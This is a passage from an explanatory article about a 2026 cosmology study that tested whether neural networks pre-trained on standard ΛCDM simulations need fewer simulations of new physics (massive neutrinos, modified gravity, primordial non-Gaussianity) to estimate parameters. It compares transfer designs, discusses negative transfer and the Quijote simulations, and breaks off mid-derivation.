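# The June 2026 JCAP study of whether AI trained on standard cosmology can learn new physics

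## What the study asked, and the background needed to follow it

Cosmologists work out what the universe contains by comparing maps of the sky with theory, and increasingly with computer simulations in which matter clumps together under gravity. A neural network can learn to make this comparison, but training it takes thousands of simulated universes, and those that include physics beyond the standard theory usually take the most computing power to produce. In *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model*, Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network needs fewer of these more demanding simulations if it is first trained on standard ones.

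Training networks on the standard model first reduced the number of new-physics simulations needed, in the best case by almost a factor of ten. In one case, though, networks trained this way gave worse estimates of the mass of neutrinos (very light particles that fill the universe in enormous numbers) and of the clumpiness of matter than networks trained on the new physics alone. All of the data came from simulations, and the study judged the networks by the error in their estimates.

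The study is by Veena Krishnaraj, Christian Kragh Jespersen and Peter Melchior of Princeton University, and Adrian Bayer, who works at both Princeton and the Flatiron Institute in New York. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in October 2025 and presented it at a workshop on machine learning and the physical sciences at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference. The *Journal of Cosmology and Astroparticle Physics* published it in June 2026, and the news site ScienceBlog gives the citation as JCAP06(2026)026. A press release came out on 10 June. The settings and results described below come from the 2025 text.

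### The standard model of cosmology

The standard cosmological model is called ΛCDM. Λ (lambda) stands for the cosmological constant, the simplest form of dark energy. It is an energy of empty space whose density stays the same as the universe expands. CDM is cold dark matter, invisible matter that moves slowly enough to gather into clumps. Dark energy entered the model after two teams announced in early 1998 that an unknown repulsive force seemed to be driving distant exploding stars away (Quanta Magazine, *What Makes Up the Cosmos?*, 2026). The cosmologist Risa Wechsler explains in SLAC's *Josh Frieman and Risa Wechsler* (2026) that the universe's contents affect how it expands and how clumpy it becomes, so researchers can study dark energy and dark matter indirectly by measuring expansion and clumpiness.

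ΛCDM does not predict how much there is of each ingredient. It leaves a handful of numbers for observers to measure, and the study varied five of them. The table gives recent values from *SPT-3G D1* (Omori, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which combined data on the cosmic microwave background (the oldest light in the universe) and on how matter has bent that light along the way. The data came from the South Pole Telescope and two other instruments.

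| Parameter | Meaning | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| Ωm | Share of today's total energy density that is matter, dark and ordinary together | 0.312 ± 0.006 |
| Ωb | Share that is ordinary matter, the kind that makes up atoms | about 0.049 |
| h | Present expansion rate, in units of 100 kilometres per second per megaparsec | 0.676 ± 0.004 |
| ns | How the strength of the first ripples in density varied with their length; a value of 1 means no variation | 0.970 ± 0.003 |
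| σ8 | How strongly matter clumps on scales of about 8 megaparsecs divided by h | 0.813 ± 0.004 |

σ8 matters most for what follows, so it deserves a fuller definition. A megaparsec is about 3.3 million light years, and 8 megaparsecs divided by h comes to almost 12 megaparsecs. Place a sphere of that radius at many random points in the universe, and record each time by what fraction the mass inside departs from the average. σ8 is the standard deviation of those fractions. (By convention cosmologists calculate it as if the clumps had gone on growing at the simple rate that holds while they are still faint.) A larger σ8 means a lumpier universe.

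Fits to the cosmic microwave background usually include a sixth free parameter, which describes how much of that light scattered off electrons on its way here. It doesn't affect where matter ends up, so simulations of matter can omit it.

### Reasons to look beyond it

An extended model is ΛCDM with one or more physical effects added, and current data give two reasons to take such models seriously. The first is that dark energy may be changing. Omori and colleagues combined the microwave background with distances from DESI, a survey that has mapped more than 14 million galaxies and quasars, and found a 2.1σ departure from constant dark energy. Adding supernovae raised it to between 2.5σ and 3.3σ, depending on the supernova catalogue. Chance alone produces a 3σ departure about once in 370 tries, and physicists usually wait for 5σ before claiming a discovery. *Cosmological constraints from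 the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (Forero-Sánchez, Novell-Masot and colleagues, 2026) reports 3.1σ from a similar combination, but the evidence weakened when the analysis included how galaxies cluster in threes as well as in pairs. The signal also seems to come from measurements of distance and not of clumpiness, according to *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear* (Mukherjee and More, 2026). Some cosmologists are already persuaded that dark energy is changing, including Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, who calls herself "very convinced" in *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026). The second reason is neutrino mass. Laboratory experiments show that the masses of the three kinds of neutrino add up to at least 0.059 electronvolts, yet *Negative neutrino mass or negative dark energy?* (Kıbrıs, Elbers and colleagues,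 2026) lists analyses that assume ΛCDM and arrive at upper limits of 0.04 to 0.06, mostly below that minimum. The newer limit from Omori and colleagues is 0.072, which removes the outright conflict, and it rises to 0.214 if dark energy may evolve. Cosmological limits on neutrino mass therefore depend a good deal on what else the analyst allows to vary.

Of these two, the study's networks estimated only neutrino mass. It counts as an added effect because the study's version of ΛCDM sets it to zero, but physicists know that neutrinos have mass. The study's other additions, a modified law of gravity and unusual statistics in the early universe, remain hypothetical.

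### From a simulated universe to a power spectrum

A simulation of the kind used here starts with more than 130 million particles spread almost evenly through a cube. Small ripples disturb the evenness, and the parameters determine their strength at each length. The computer then applies gravity step by step until the present day. Regions with slightly more matter than average pull in their surroundings and grow, forming a web of dense knots and strands separated by large voids.

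Each knot's position depends on the random starting ripples. A second run with the same five parameters but a different random start puts the knots elsewhere. The parameters control the statistics of the pattern, so cosmologists discard the positions and keep a statistical summary, most commonly the power spectrum.

To compute it, one first expresses the density ρ at each point x as a departure from the average density ρ̄:

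δ(x) = (ρ(x) − ρ̄) / ρ̄

Any such pattern is a sum of waves of many lengths, as a musical chord is a sum of tones. A wave of length λ has the wavenumber k = 2π/λ, so larger structures have smaller k. The power spectrum P(k) is, up to a constant factor, the average squared strength of all the waves with wavenumber k. It measures how much matter clumps at each length scale. Krishnaraj and colleagues reduced each simulated universe to 79 numbers, the values of P(k) at 79 wavenumbers between 0.0089 and 0.5 h per megaparsec. These correspond to wavelengths from about 700 down to about 13 megaparsecs divided by h.

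Each parameter changes this curve in its own way. Raising σ8 lifts it, changing ns tilts it, and Ωm and h together move its peak. Ordinary matter adds a faint series of wiggles, left by sound waves in the hot early universe. Extended models change the curve too, and Forero-Sánchez and colleagues note that the full shape of the galaxy power spectrum is sensitive to neutrino mass and to modified gravity. Neutrinos move too fast to settle into small clumps, so giving them mass lowers the curve at small scales. A smaller σ8 also lowers it there. Cosmologists call this a degeneracy, meaning that two parameters change the data in nearly the same way, and it explains the study's bad result.

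The power spectrum also misses much of the web-like pattern, because it records the strength of the waves but not how their crests line up. For the neutrino case, the team therefore also tried the marked power spectrum, which weights each place by its local density and is more sensitive to neutrino mass. Both summaries describe all the matter in the cube, including dark matter. Astronomers can't observe all of that matter directly with a telescope and have to infer it from galaxies or from bent light.

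### How a network learns the parameters

A simulation starts with known parameters and produces a power spectrum. An observer measures the power spectrum and has to infer the parameters. On the largest scales, theorists can do this by fitting formulas to the data. On smaller scales, where clumps of matter have collapsed and merged, the formulas are less accurate, so researchers use simulations instead. In simulation-based inference, they run many simulations with known parameters and use them to learn how to infer parameters from data. Williamson, Makinen and colleagues (2026), in *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 results*, for example, applied this method to real observations, using maps of how matter distorts the images of distant galaxies.

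The study uses a neural network, which is a series of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The network takes the 79 values of the power spectrum as input and outputs estimates of the parameters. The weights start at random values, so the first estimates are worthless. The researchers chose the parameters for every simulated universe, so they can check the estimates against the true values. A program computes the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the two after rescaling each parameter to run from 0 to 1. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces this error, and repeats the process over the whole training set many times.

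Krishnaraj and colleagues trained their networks on 70% of each set of simulations, used 15% to decide when to stop training, and kept the last 15% for the final test, so the reported errors come from simulated universes not used in training. The networks give one best estimate per parameter, whereas many other applications of simulation-based inference produce a posterior, the full probability distribution of a parameter given the data.

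The network needs many simulations partly because the parameters can be combined in so many ways. Trying ten values for each of five parameters would take 100,000 simulations. In practice, researchers run fewer, spread them across the whole range, and rely on the network to fill the gaps, which works less well when the simulations are farther apart. The other reason is that every simulation has its own random start, and from a few examples a network cannot tell whether σ8 or chance caused a bump.

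Extended models make both problems worse, because the simulations have to vary each added parameter too. Each run also tends to need more computation. Simulating a universe with massive neutrinos, for example, requires a second set of particles as numerous as the first. This is why the team could draw on more than 32,000 ΛCDM simulations but only 1,000 to about 2,000 for each extended model, an imbalance the study set out to exploit.

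### Pre-training, fine-tuning and training from scratch

Transfer learning means reusing what a network learned on one task to learn another. The team first pre-trained a network on ΛCDM simulations only. They then fine-tuned it, continuing from the pre-trained weights, on a smaller set of extended-model simulations. For comparison, they also trained networks from scratch, starting with random weights and using only extended-model simulations. If pre-training helps, the fine-tuned network should need fewer extended-model simulations to reach a given error than the network trained from scratch.

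There is good reason to expect pre-training on ΛCDM to help. Matter clumps in much the same way whether or not neutrinos have a little mass, and a network that has already learned the link between Ωm and the peak of the power spectrum should have little need to relearn it. Foundation models, large networks that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses, rely on the same approach. Krishnaraj and colleagues describe their study as a probe of whether ΛCDM could provide a similar base for learning physics beyond it. They also knew from work in other fields that pre-training can leave a network worse off than training from scratch, an outcome researchers call negative transfer.

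Cosmologists had used transfer learning before, but for an easier task. In *Transfer learning for multifidelity simulation-based inference in cosmology* (2025), Saoulis, Piras and colleagues moved a network from rough simulations, which need less compute, to accurate ones of the same physics. Krishnaraj and colleagues cite two more papers from that year along the same lines, one with Bayer as a co-author. The second stage of training in such work is mostly a correction, because both sets of simulations have the same parameters and differ only in how accurately they reproduce those parameters' effects. New physics is harder because it changes what the data mean. In a ΛCDM simulation, a shortage of small-scale clumping can only come from the five standard parameters or from chance, so a network trained there is likely to interpret it as a low σ8. Once neutrinos have mass, they are another possible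 cause of the same shortage, one that the first stage of training did not cover.

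## The simulated universes and the new physics put into them

All the universes in the study came from Quijote, a public collection of simulations. *The Quijote simulations* (Villaescusa-Navarro, Hahn and colleagues, 2019) describes the original 44,100 runs, which used more than 35 million core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour) and filled over a petabyte of storage. They were made to test how much researchers can learn about the cosmological parameters from different summaries of the matter distribution, and to provide enough examples to train machine learning programs. The collection has since grown to more than 82,000 runs, according to the project's website, Quijote simulations. Krishnaraj and colleagues used five sets from it, one for pre-training and four for fine-tuning.

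| Set | Runs | ΛCDM parameters | Added parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΛCDM | 32,768 | all five vary | none |
| Massive neutrinos | 2,000 | all five vary | Mν from 0.01 to 1.0 eV; w from −1.3 to −0.7 |
| f(R) gravity | 2,048 | all five vary | f_R0 from −3×10⁻⁴ to 0; Mν from 0.01 to 1.0 eV |
| Equilateral f_NL | 1,000 | four vary, Ωb fixed | f_NL from −600 to 600 |
| Local f_NL | 1,000 | all five fixed | f_NL from −300 to 300 |

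Each extended universe is a complete simulation with the new physics built in from the start, not added afterward to telescope data or a finished ΛCDM run. According to the Quijote simulations' *Latin-hypercubes* page, the project publishes the parameters of every run, so Krishnaraj and colleagues knew how much new physics each universe contained.

### Inside a single run

Each run fills a cube with 512³ particles, or about 134 million. Each side of the cube is 1,000 megaparsecs divided by h, or nearly 5 billion light years for the measured value of h. A particle that leaves through one face comes back in through the opposite one. With typical parameters, each particle represents about a trillion solar masses, roughly the mass of the Milky Way and its dark matter, so these simulations cannot show individual galaxies. The smallest clumps they resolve have the mass of a group of galaxies. This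 resolution is coarse, but the shortest waves in the study's power spectra are still about six times as long as the average gap between particles.

A run starts at redshift 127, when the universe was 128 times smaller in every direction than today and about 12 million years old. Matter was still spread so evenly that formulas describe it well. The program lays the particles on a regular grid and nudges each one to create the chosen ripples. A second program, Gadget-III, then applies gravity. Adding up the pull between every pair of particles would take too long, so Gadget-III treats nearby matter in groups and calculates the long-range pull on a mesh.

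### What the new physics costs

Krishnaraj and colleagues justify their approach partly on the grounds that extended simulations often need far more computing time than ΛCDM ones. The published figures closest to the Quijote runs suggest a smaller gap. Orjuela-Quintana, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *MG-NECOLA*, put one f(R) run at about 500 CPU-hours. For standard gravity, *Learning the Universe* (2025) reports about 9,000 CPU-hours for a simulation with the same particle density and 27 times the volume, which scales to about 330 for a box of Quijote's size. The f(R) run therefore uses about one and a half times as much CPU time. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different projects that may have used different processors and settings.

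The extra computing time also depends on the kind of physics. Massive neutrinos double the number of particles, and modified gravity needs an extra force calculation. Changing f_NL alters only the starting ripples, and the run then proceeds exactly like a ΛCDM one, so it should take about as long. Any saving for the two f_NL sets therefore has to come from needing fewer runs.

At 330 hours per run, the 32,768 ΛCDM simulations would have taken about 11 million CPU-hours, against roughly 1 million for the whole f(R) set. Running the larger set just to reduce the number of f(R) simulations would therefore take more computing time than it saved. Pre-training saves computing time because the ΛCDM runs already exist and researchers can reuse them for any number of extensions.

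Other methods can also reduce the computing time. Orjuela-Quintana and colleagues trained a network to correct fast, approximate f(R) simulations, reducing the time per universe from about 500 hours to 20 minutes. The corrected simulations' power spectra stayed within about 1% of those from full simulations at the scales that Krishnaraj and colleagues used. But the method failed in two test universes that combined f(R) gravity with heavy neutrinos, a combination found throughout the transfer study's f(R) set.

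### The ΛCDM set

The pre-training runs form the Big Sobol Sequence. A Sobol sequence fills a space evenly with points, and here each point is a combination of the five parameters. The Quijote simulations' *Big Sobol Sequence* page gives ranges of 0.1 to 0.5 for Ωm, 0.02 to 0.08 for Ωb, 0.5 to 0.9 for h, 0.8 to 1.2 for ns, and 0.6 to 1.0 for σ8.

These ranges are far wider than the uncertainties in astronomers' measurements. Omori and colleagues measured σ8 to within 0.004, and the simulated range is a hundred times as wide. The expected number of simulated universes, out of 32,768, that fall within two standard deviations of the measured Ωm, h, ns and σ8 all at once is about 0.1. The set probably doesn't contain a close copy of our universe, so a network trained on it has to infer what happens near the real values from more distant examples.

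### Massive neutrinos

Neutrinos come in three kinds and change from one to another as they travel. This oscillation requires the kinds to differ in mass, so at least two of them must have mass. Their total mass is still unknown.

Neutrinos stream out of small clumps of matter, so they count towards the average density of matter but add almost nothing to the clumps' gravity. The clumps therefore grow more slowly. In a standard approximation, small-scale power falls by about eight times the neutrinos' share of all matter. For a total neutrino mass of 0.06 eV, that share is about 0.45% and the drop is a little under 4%. At 1 eV, the top of the simulated range, the share would be about 7.5%. The approximation is no longer accurate there, but small-scale power falls by roughly half.

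Those figures compare universes that start from the same ripples. Quijote sets σ8 and Mν independently, so a run with heavy neutrinos starts from stronger ripples to reach its assigned σ8. It then differs mainly in the shape of its power spectrum, which is a subtler clue than a simple loss of power. This is part of the reason the two parameters are hard to tell apart.

Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues simulate the neutrinos with the second set of particles, which they place on its own grid, offset by half a cell from the dark matter. Each neutrino particle gets a random extra velocity drawn from the distribution that theory predicts for the hot early universe. Many move so fast that they cross the cube several times, which smears out their small-scale pattern and replaces it with random noise. The team found that this noise hardly affects the power spectrum of all matter combined.

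The neutrino runs also differ from the ΛCDM set in how they were simulated. The ΛCDM runs, which have massless neutrinos, set the particles' starting displacements with second-order perturbation theory, while the neutrino and f(R) runs use the simpler, less accurate Zel'dovich approximation. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues ran 500 additional standard universes with the simpler formula for comparison with the neutrino runs, so the difference evidently matters for delicate work. The ΛCDM set also used slightly stricter accuracy settings for gravity. Fine-tuning therefore had to account for small changes of method as well as the new physics, though these changes probably have little effect compared with a large neutrino mass.

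### Why the networks did not estimate w

In the neutrino runs, each universe also has a different value of w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. A cosmological constant has w = −1. Krishnaraj and colleagues left w out of the networks' targets.

According to the Quijote simulations' *Dark energy* page, these are ordinary simulations with a different expansion history. Changing w alters how quickly the universe expanded at each stage, and so how quickly matter clumped. But each run is also assigned a value of σ8, which describes how clumpy matter is today. Two universes with different w but the same σ8 therefore end up with nearly the same power spectrum, and a single snapshot doesn't show that their matter clumped at different rates.

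In early tests the networks learned nothing useful about w, and asking for it seemed to make the other estimates worse. Snapshots from several dates would help, because they show structure growing. Maps that infer distances from redshifts, as astronomers' maps do, might also help, because the motions of galaxies shift their apparent positions in such maps, and those motions depend partly on how fast structure is growing. The study worked in real space, using the particles' true positions.

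The simulations would not closely match the changing dark energy that DESI's data suggest, because w differs between simulated universes but stays constant over time within each one.

### Modified gravity

The equations of general relativity follow from an expression in which the curvature of spacetime, written R, appears on its own. f(R) gravity adds a function of R to that expression. Quijote uses a version that Wayne Hu and Ignacy Sawicki proposed in 2007, in which the universe expands as it does in ΛCDM and only the way matter clumps is different.

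The added function creates a new field, which carries an extra attraction that physicists call a fifth force. Where the new field is weak and screening (explained below) plays no part, the strength of gravity compared with Newton's value is

G_eff / G = 1 + (1/3) × k² / (k² + a²m²)

Here k is the wavenumber, a is the size of the universe relative to today, and m is the mass of the particle associated with the field. On large scales, k is small, so the last term almost vanishes and gravity is normal. On small scales, the fraction approaches 1 and gravity becomes a third stronger. The parameter f_R0 is the present background value of the field. It is negative by convention, and values further from zero give the fifth force a longer reach.

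If gravity were a third stronger in the solar system, we would detect it. The fifth force escapes detection there because m grows where matter is dense, which shrinks the force's reach to almost nothing. This effect, called chameleon screening, restores ordinary gravity inside massive clumps, but the fifth force still acts in the voids. Overall, matter still clumps more. For f_R0 = −5×10⁻⁵, Orjuela-Quintana and colleagues cite a power spectrum about 20% higher at wavenumbers above roughly 0.1 h per megaparsec. The study includes f_R0 values up to six times that magnitude.

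Screening is also why the simulations need extra computing. The field at any point depends on the surrounding density and on its own value, so no simple formula gives that value. *Euclid preparation. Simulations and nonlinearities beyond ΛCDM. 1. Numerical methods and validation* (2024) describes how MG-Gadget, the program used for these runs, starts from a guess and corrects it repeatedly until the remaining error is small, on a grid that is finer where matter is dense. The fifth force produces much smaller accelerations than the strongest ones from ordinary gravity, so the program can update it less often, a shortcut that *Realistic simulations of galaxy formation in f(R) modified gravity* (2019) traces to MG-Gadget.

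This set also varies neutrino mass, according to the Quijote simulations' *Modified Gravity* page. Heavy neutrinos reduce small-scale clumping and the fifth force increases it, so the two effects can partly cancel. Modified gravity also makes σ8 ambiguous. One version gives the clumpiness the universe would have had under general relativity, and the other includes the fifth force. The project's documentation recommends the second, but Krishnaraj and colleagues chose the first because it means the same thing in the ΛCDM runs. That choice is sensible for transfer learning, but it means the network has to predict a quantity that isn't the actual clumpiness of the simulated universe.

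### Unusual statistics in the early universe

The last two sets change the early ripples from which cosmic structure grew. The simplest theories of the early universe predict that the strength of the ripples at random points follows a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, and that ripples of different wavelengths are independent. The power spectrum then contains all the statistical information about them. The parameter f_NL measures a departure from this prediction, and *Quijote-PNG* (Coulton, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the simulations that include it.

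For the local pattern, the definition is short. Let φ be a gravitational potential that follows the bell curve exactly. The potential in the simulated universe is then

Φ(x) = φ(x) + f_NL × [φ(x)² − ⟨φ²⟩]

where ⟨φ²⟩ is the average of φ². The correction at each point depends only on φ at that same point, hence the name. It links long ripples to short ones, making the short ones stronger in some regions and weaker in others. Since φ varies by only a few parts in 100,000, even an f_NL of 300 changes the potential by about one percent. The equilateral pattern instead links waves of similar length, and takes its name from the triangle that three such waves form when drawn as arrows. Theorists associate the local pattern with more than one field being active in the first instant of the universe, and the equilateral pattern with unusual behaviour of a single field.

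Either pattern leaves the starting power spectrum almost unchanged. The effect on the spectrum appears later, as gravity mixes waves of different lengths and the rarest, heaviest clumps become more or less common. The signal is therefore faint in the kind of data the networks received.

The two f_NL sets also differ in which other parameters vary. In the equilateral runs, four of the five ΛCDM parameters range as widely as they do in pre-training. In the local runs, all five are fixed and only f_NL varies. What a network has learned about Ωm or σ8 is therefore no use there, and pre-training brought no benefit, as one would expect. Krishnaraj and colleagues kept the local set to show what happens when the two stages of training cover different parameter ranges.

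### How much of this physics the data still allow

Much of the simulated new physics is far stronger than observations allow. The table compares each simulated range with the observational limits and estimates the share of runs that fall within them, assuming the values are evenly spread.

| Parameter | Simulated range | Range that observations allow | Share of runs inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mν, constant dark energy | 0.01 to 1.0 eV | 0.059 to 0.072 eV | about 1% |
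| Mν, evolving dark energy | 0.01 to 1.0 eV | 0.059 to 0.214 eV | about 16% |
| f_R0 | −3×10⁻⁴ to 0 | about −10⁻⁵ to 0 | about 3% |
| Equilateral f_NL | −600 to 600 | about −120 to 68 | about 16% |
| Local f_NL | −300 to 300 | about −11 to 9 | about 3% |

The lower limit on neutrino mass comes from oscillation experiments cited by Kıbrıs and colleagues, and the upper limits come from Omori and colleagues. About 100 of the 2,000 neutrino runs fall below that minimum. Orjuela-Quintana and colleagues give the limit on f_R0, relying on papers from 2013 and 2015, so newer data may tighten it. For f_NL, the Planck satellite team measured −26 ± 47 for the equilateral pattern and −0.9 ± 5.1 for the local one from the microwave background, both consistent with zero. The table allows two standard deviations on either side of these values.

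Simulating such wide ranges is useful for two reasons. If every training universe had a neutrino mass between 0.059 and 0.072 eV, a network could output 0.065 eV every time, regardless of the data, and never be far wrong. A network trained only within today's limits would also be of little use if those limits changed.

But a wide range makes the test easier in one respect, because a strong effect is easier to distinguish from chance. It also affects how to read the errors. On the study's scale from 0 to 1, the gap between 0.059 and 0.072 eV is only 0.013 wide, so a network would need a mean squared error below about 0.0002 to place a neutrino mass within it. The study's average errors also include many universes where the mass is ten times larger.

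Pre-training might do better or worse with the weaker effects that remain possible. A universe with very light neutrinos is closer to ΛCDM, so more of what a network learned in the first stage should still apply. But the signal the network has to detect is also smaller and easier to mistake for a slightly different σ8. Testing this would require analyzing the runs near the bottom of each range separately, and the neutrino set has only about 26 runs between 0.059 and 0.072 eV.

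## The neural network and three ways of reusing what it had learned

The AI in this study is a small neural network of a kind that researchers have used for decades. It takes in 79 numbers and puts out six or seven. It shares little with a chatbot beyond layers and adjustable weights. For the neutrino case, the team's settings allowed networks with 350 to about 544,000 weights, while large language models have billions.

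### From a power spectrum to parameter estimates

The network is fully connected, so each unit, or neuron, receives a number from every neuron in the previous layer. The input layer holds the 79 values of the power spectrum or the marked power spectrum, taken at evenly spaced wavenumbers. Up to three hidden layers follow, each with 4 to 500 neurons. A hidden neuron adds up its weighted inputs and multiplies the sum by 0.2 if it is negative. Without this step, the network could compute only weighted sums of its inputs, which requires no hidden layers.

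The output layer has one neuron per parameter. Each neuron converts its sum z to a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). To match, Krishnaraj and colleagues rescaled every parameter so that its simulated range runs from 0 to 1. An output of 0.5 therefore means 0.8 for σ8 and 0.505 eV for neutrino mass. As a result, the network can never estimate a value outside the range chosen for the rescaling.

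The neutrino case needs six outputs, five for the ΛCDM parameters and one for Mν. The f(R) case needs seven because its simulations vary both Mν and f_R0. The two f_NL cases each have six, but some of the ΛCDM parameters are fixed in those simulations, so the network only has to learn a constant value for each fixed parameter.

The table shows how many simulated universes the 70/15/15 split leaves for each purpose.

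| Set | Outputs | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΛCDM | 5, plus any dummy nodes | about 22,900 | about 4,900 | about 4,900 |
| Massive neutrinos | 6 | 1,400 | 300 | 300 |
| f(R) gravity | 7 | about 1,430 | about 307 | about 307 |
| Equilateral f_NL | 6 | 700 | 150 | 150 |
| Local f_NL | 6 | 700 | 150 | 150 |

The team then trained on smaller and smaller portions of the training set to see how the error grew, but kept the validation and test sets at full size. Fine-tuning a neutrino network on 50 simulations therefore also used 300 validation simulations to determine when to stop training. Someone copying the method who could run only 50 neutrino simulations in total would have to take the validation set out of those 50.

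### How the training works

For n universes and p parameters, the mean squared error is

MSE = (1 / np) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (ŷᵢⱼ − yᵢⱼ)²

where yᵢⱼ is the true value of parameter j in universe i, on the scale from 0 to 1, and ŷᵢⱼ is the network's estimate. If the true values of a parameter are spread evenly, a network that ignores the data and always answers 0.5 has an error of 1/12, or about 0.083, on that parameter. Anything the network learns from the power spectrum should bring the error below that.

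Training goes through the simulations in batches of 32. After each batch, the program calculates the gradient of the error, which is how fast the error would rise or fall as each weight changes. It then uses the gradient to take a small step, adjusting the weights to reduce the error. One pass through all 1,400 neutrino simulations takes 44 steps. The rule for turning gradients into steps is AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter introduced in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017). AdamW keeps running averages of recent gradients so that one unusual batch doesn't change the weights too much. It also shrinks every weight by a tiny fraction at each step, independently of the error. This weight decay discourages the network from relying on a few very large weights that happen to fit the training examples.

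A small training set makes overfitting likely, where the network learns random fluctuations in its examples instead of the effects of the parameters. The team used two other standard methods to prevent this. Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each step, so the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Early stopping ends training once the validation error has gone 50 passes without falling by more than a millionth. No run went beyond 1,000 passes.

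This leaves several settings to choose: the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, the strength of weight decay and dropout, and the learning rate, which scales each step. The team used a program called Optuna to choose them. It tried 100 combinations, proposing new ones that resembled the more successful earlier ones and stopping trials that were going badly. The reported errors are medians over the ten best networks.

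The learning rate could be between 0.00001 and 0.1 in pre-training, but only between 0.000001 and 0.001 in fine-tuning. A low learning rate helps a network keep what it has already learned, which a few large updates could erase, but it can also limit the network's accuracy. In *Transfer learning for multifidelity simulation-based inference in cosmology*, fine-tuned networks were slightly less accurate than networks trained directly on a large set of accurate simulations, and raising the learning rate closed the gap. Krishnaraj and colleagues give no separate range for networks trained from scratch, so it's unclear whether those networks could use higher learning rates than the fine-tuned ones.

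### Three designs for the second stage

The study compares the transfer designs with a network trained from scratch. The transfer designs all start from a network pre-trained on ΛCDM simulations, and the team used 22,000 of these simulations when it compared the designs. All the transfer designs have to deal with the pre-trained network's lack of an output for neutrino mass, since ΛCDM has five parameters and the neutrino case has six.

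The team's preferred solution is to include the missing outputs from the beginning. For the neutrino case, the network has six outputs during pre-training on ΛCDM simulations, but only five count toward the error. The sixth is a dummy node. When fine-tuning begins, the team assigns this node to Mν and starts counting its error. All the weights in the network continue to change. The f(R) case works the same way with two dummy nodes, one for Mν and one for f_R0.

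The team also tried pre-training without dummy nodes. This network had five outputs during pre-training. Before fine-tuning, the team added a sixth output with random weights and kept the pre-trained weights in the rest of the network. As before, all the weights could change during fine-tuning.

The remaining design, which Krishnaraj and colleagues call "attach head", freezes the network's weights after pre-training on ΛCDM. The network's last hidden layer has only ten neurons, the number the team found worked best. The team runs each extended-model power spectrum through the network and records the ten outputs of this layer, called features. A new network, which machine learning researchers call a head, then learns to estimate all six parameters from these ten features instead of the original 79 values.

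### How the designs compared

The dummy-node design did best, the design with random new outputs came next, and the frozen design did worst. The frozen design often suffered negative transfer so severe that its total error over all parameters exceeded that of networks trained from scratch. The gaps were clearest with many fine-tuning simulations. With fewer than about 100, the frozen design did roughly as well as the others.

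The plots' axes give a rough idea of the size of the differences. For the ordinary power spectrum, the axis for the squared error in σ8 runs to about 0.0018 in a plot of dummy-node networks and networks trained from scratch, and to about 0.003 in the plot that includes the other two designs. These limits correspond to typical errors of about 0.04 and 0.055 in σ8 itself.

The team made this comparison only for massive neutrinos, using both the ordinary and the marked power spectrum. It then used dummy nodes for f(R) gravity and f_NL without testing the alternatives, so although the ranking may well hold in those cases, the study doesn't show that it does.

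Krishnaraj and colleagues convincingly attribute the frozen design's failure to features that are too rigidly tied to ΛCDM. Pre-training shapes the ten features to help estimate five parameters, and nothing in that process preserves details that would only be useful for a sixth. If two universes differ in neutrino mass but the frozen layers turn both power spectra into nearly the same ten numbers, no later network can tell them apart, however many simulations it trains on. This would explain why the frozen design fell behind as the number of simulations grew. With very few simulations, having only ten inputs probably makes up for some of this loss, because the new network has fewer weights to learn.

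Experiments on images suggest the same thing. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, trained an eight-layer network to recognise 500 kinds of object, copied some of its layers into a new network, and trained the new network on 500 other kinds. The first two layers worked almost perfectly for the new task even when frozen, but later layers did worse. Middle layers did worse mainly because they had been separated from layers they had learned to work with, and layers nearer the output mainly because they had become specialised for the original objects. When the copied layers could keep learning, the new networks did slightly better than ones trained only on the new objects. The frozen cosmology design keeps every pre-trained layer up to the last hidden one, including those most likely to be specialised.

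Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, also found that training all the weights gave higher average accuracy than training only a new output layer, 85% against 83%, when the test images resembled the fine-tuning images. When the test images were of a different kind, training only the output layer did better, by 66% to 59%. The cosmology networks were tested under the first condition, since their test universes came from the same set as their fine-tuning universes.

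Freezing layers doesn't always hurt performance in cosmology either. In *OmniCosmos* (2025), a network pre-trained on particle collisions did about as well on cosmological tasks with its main layers frozen as with all of them free to change.

### Why dummy nodes might help

The success of the dummy nodes is harder to explain. The team suggests that the nodes give the network more capacity to represent new physics, and cites earlier work in which additional units or "bottleneck structures" made networks easier to transfer. The paper's abstract also attributes the best performance to bottleneck structures.

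That earlier work offers little direct support. Yosinski and colleagues tested which layers to copy and whether to freeze them, but did not add spare outputs. In *Information-Ordered Bottlenecks for Adaptive Semantic Compression*, Ho, Zhao and Wandelt (2023) studied ways to compress data and defined a bottleneck as an internal layer with fewer numbers than the network's input or output. A dummy node widens the output layer, so it isn't a bottleneck in this sense. The ten-neuron layer in the frozen design is a bottleneck, and that design came last.

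The capacity argument also runs into trouble with the training procedure itself. During pre-training, the error for the neutrino case contains only the five ΛCDM outputs:

MSE = (1 / 5n) × Σᵢ [(ŷᵢ₁ − yᵢ₁)² + … + (ŷᵢ₅ − yᵢ₅)²]

The dummy output ŷᵢ₆ doesn't appear in the error, so the gradient of the weights leading into the dummy node is exactly zero. The hidden layers get no signal from the dummy node either, so they should learn what they would have learned without it, apart from differences due to random numbers. If their hidden layers are the same, the networks with and without dummy nodes have the same number of inputs, outputs and weights once fine-tuning begins, so neither has more capacity.

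The two designs can still differ in the weights leading into the new output when fine-tuning starts. The rest of this explanation is an inference from the method the team describes, which the team did not test. In AdamW, weight decay acts separately from the error gradient, so it continues to shrink a weight even when the gradient is zero. If each step removes a fraction d of the weight, then after T steps

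w_T = (1 − d)ᵀ × w₀

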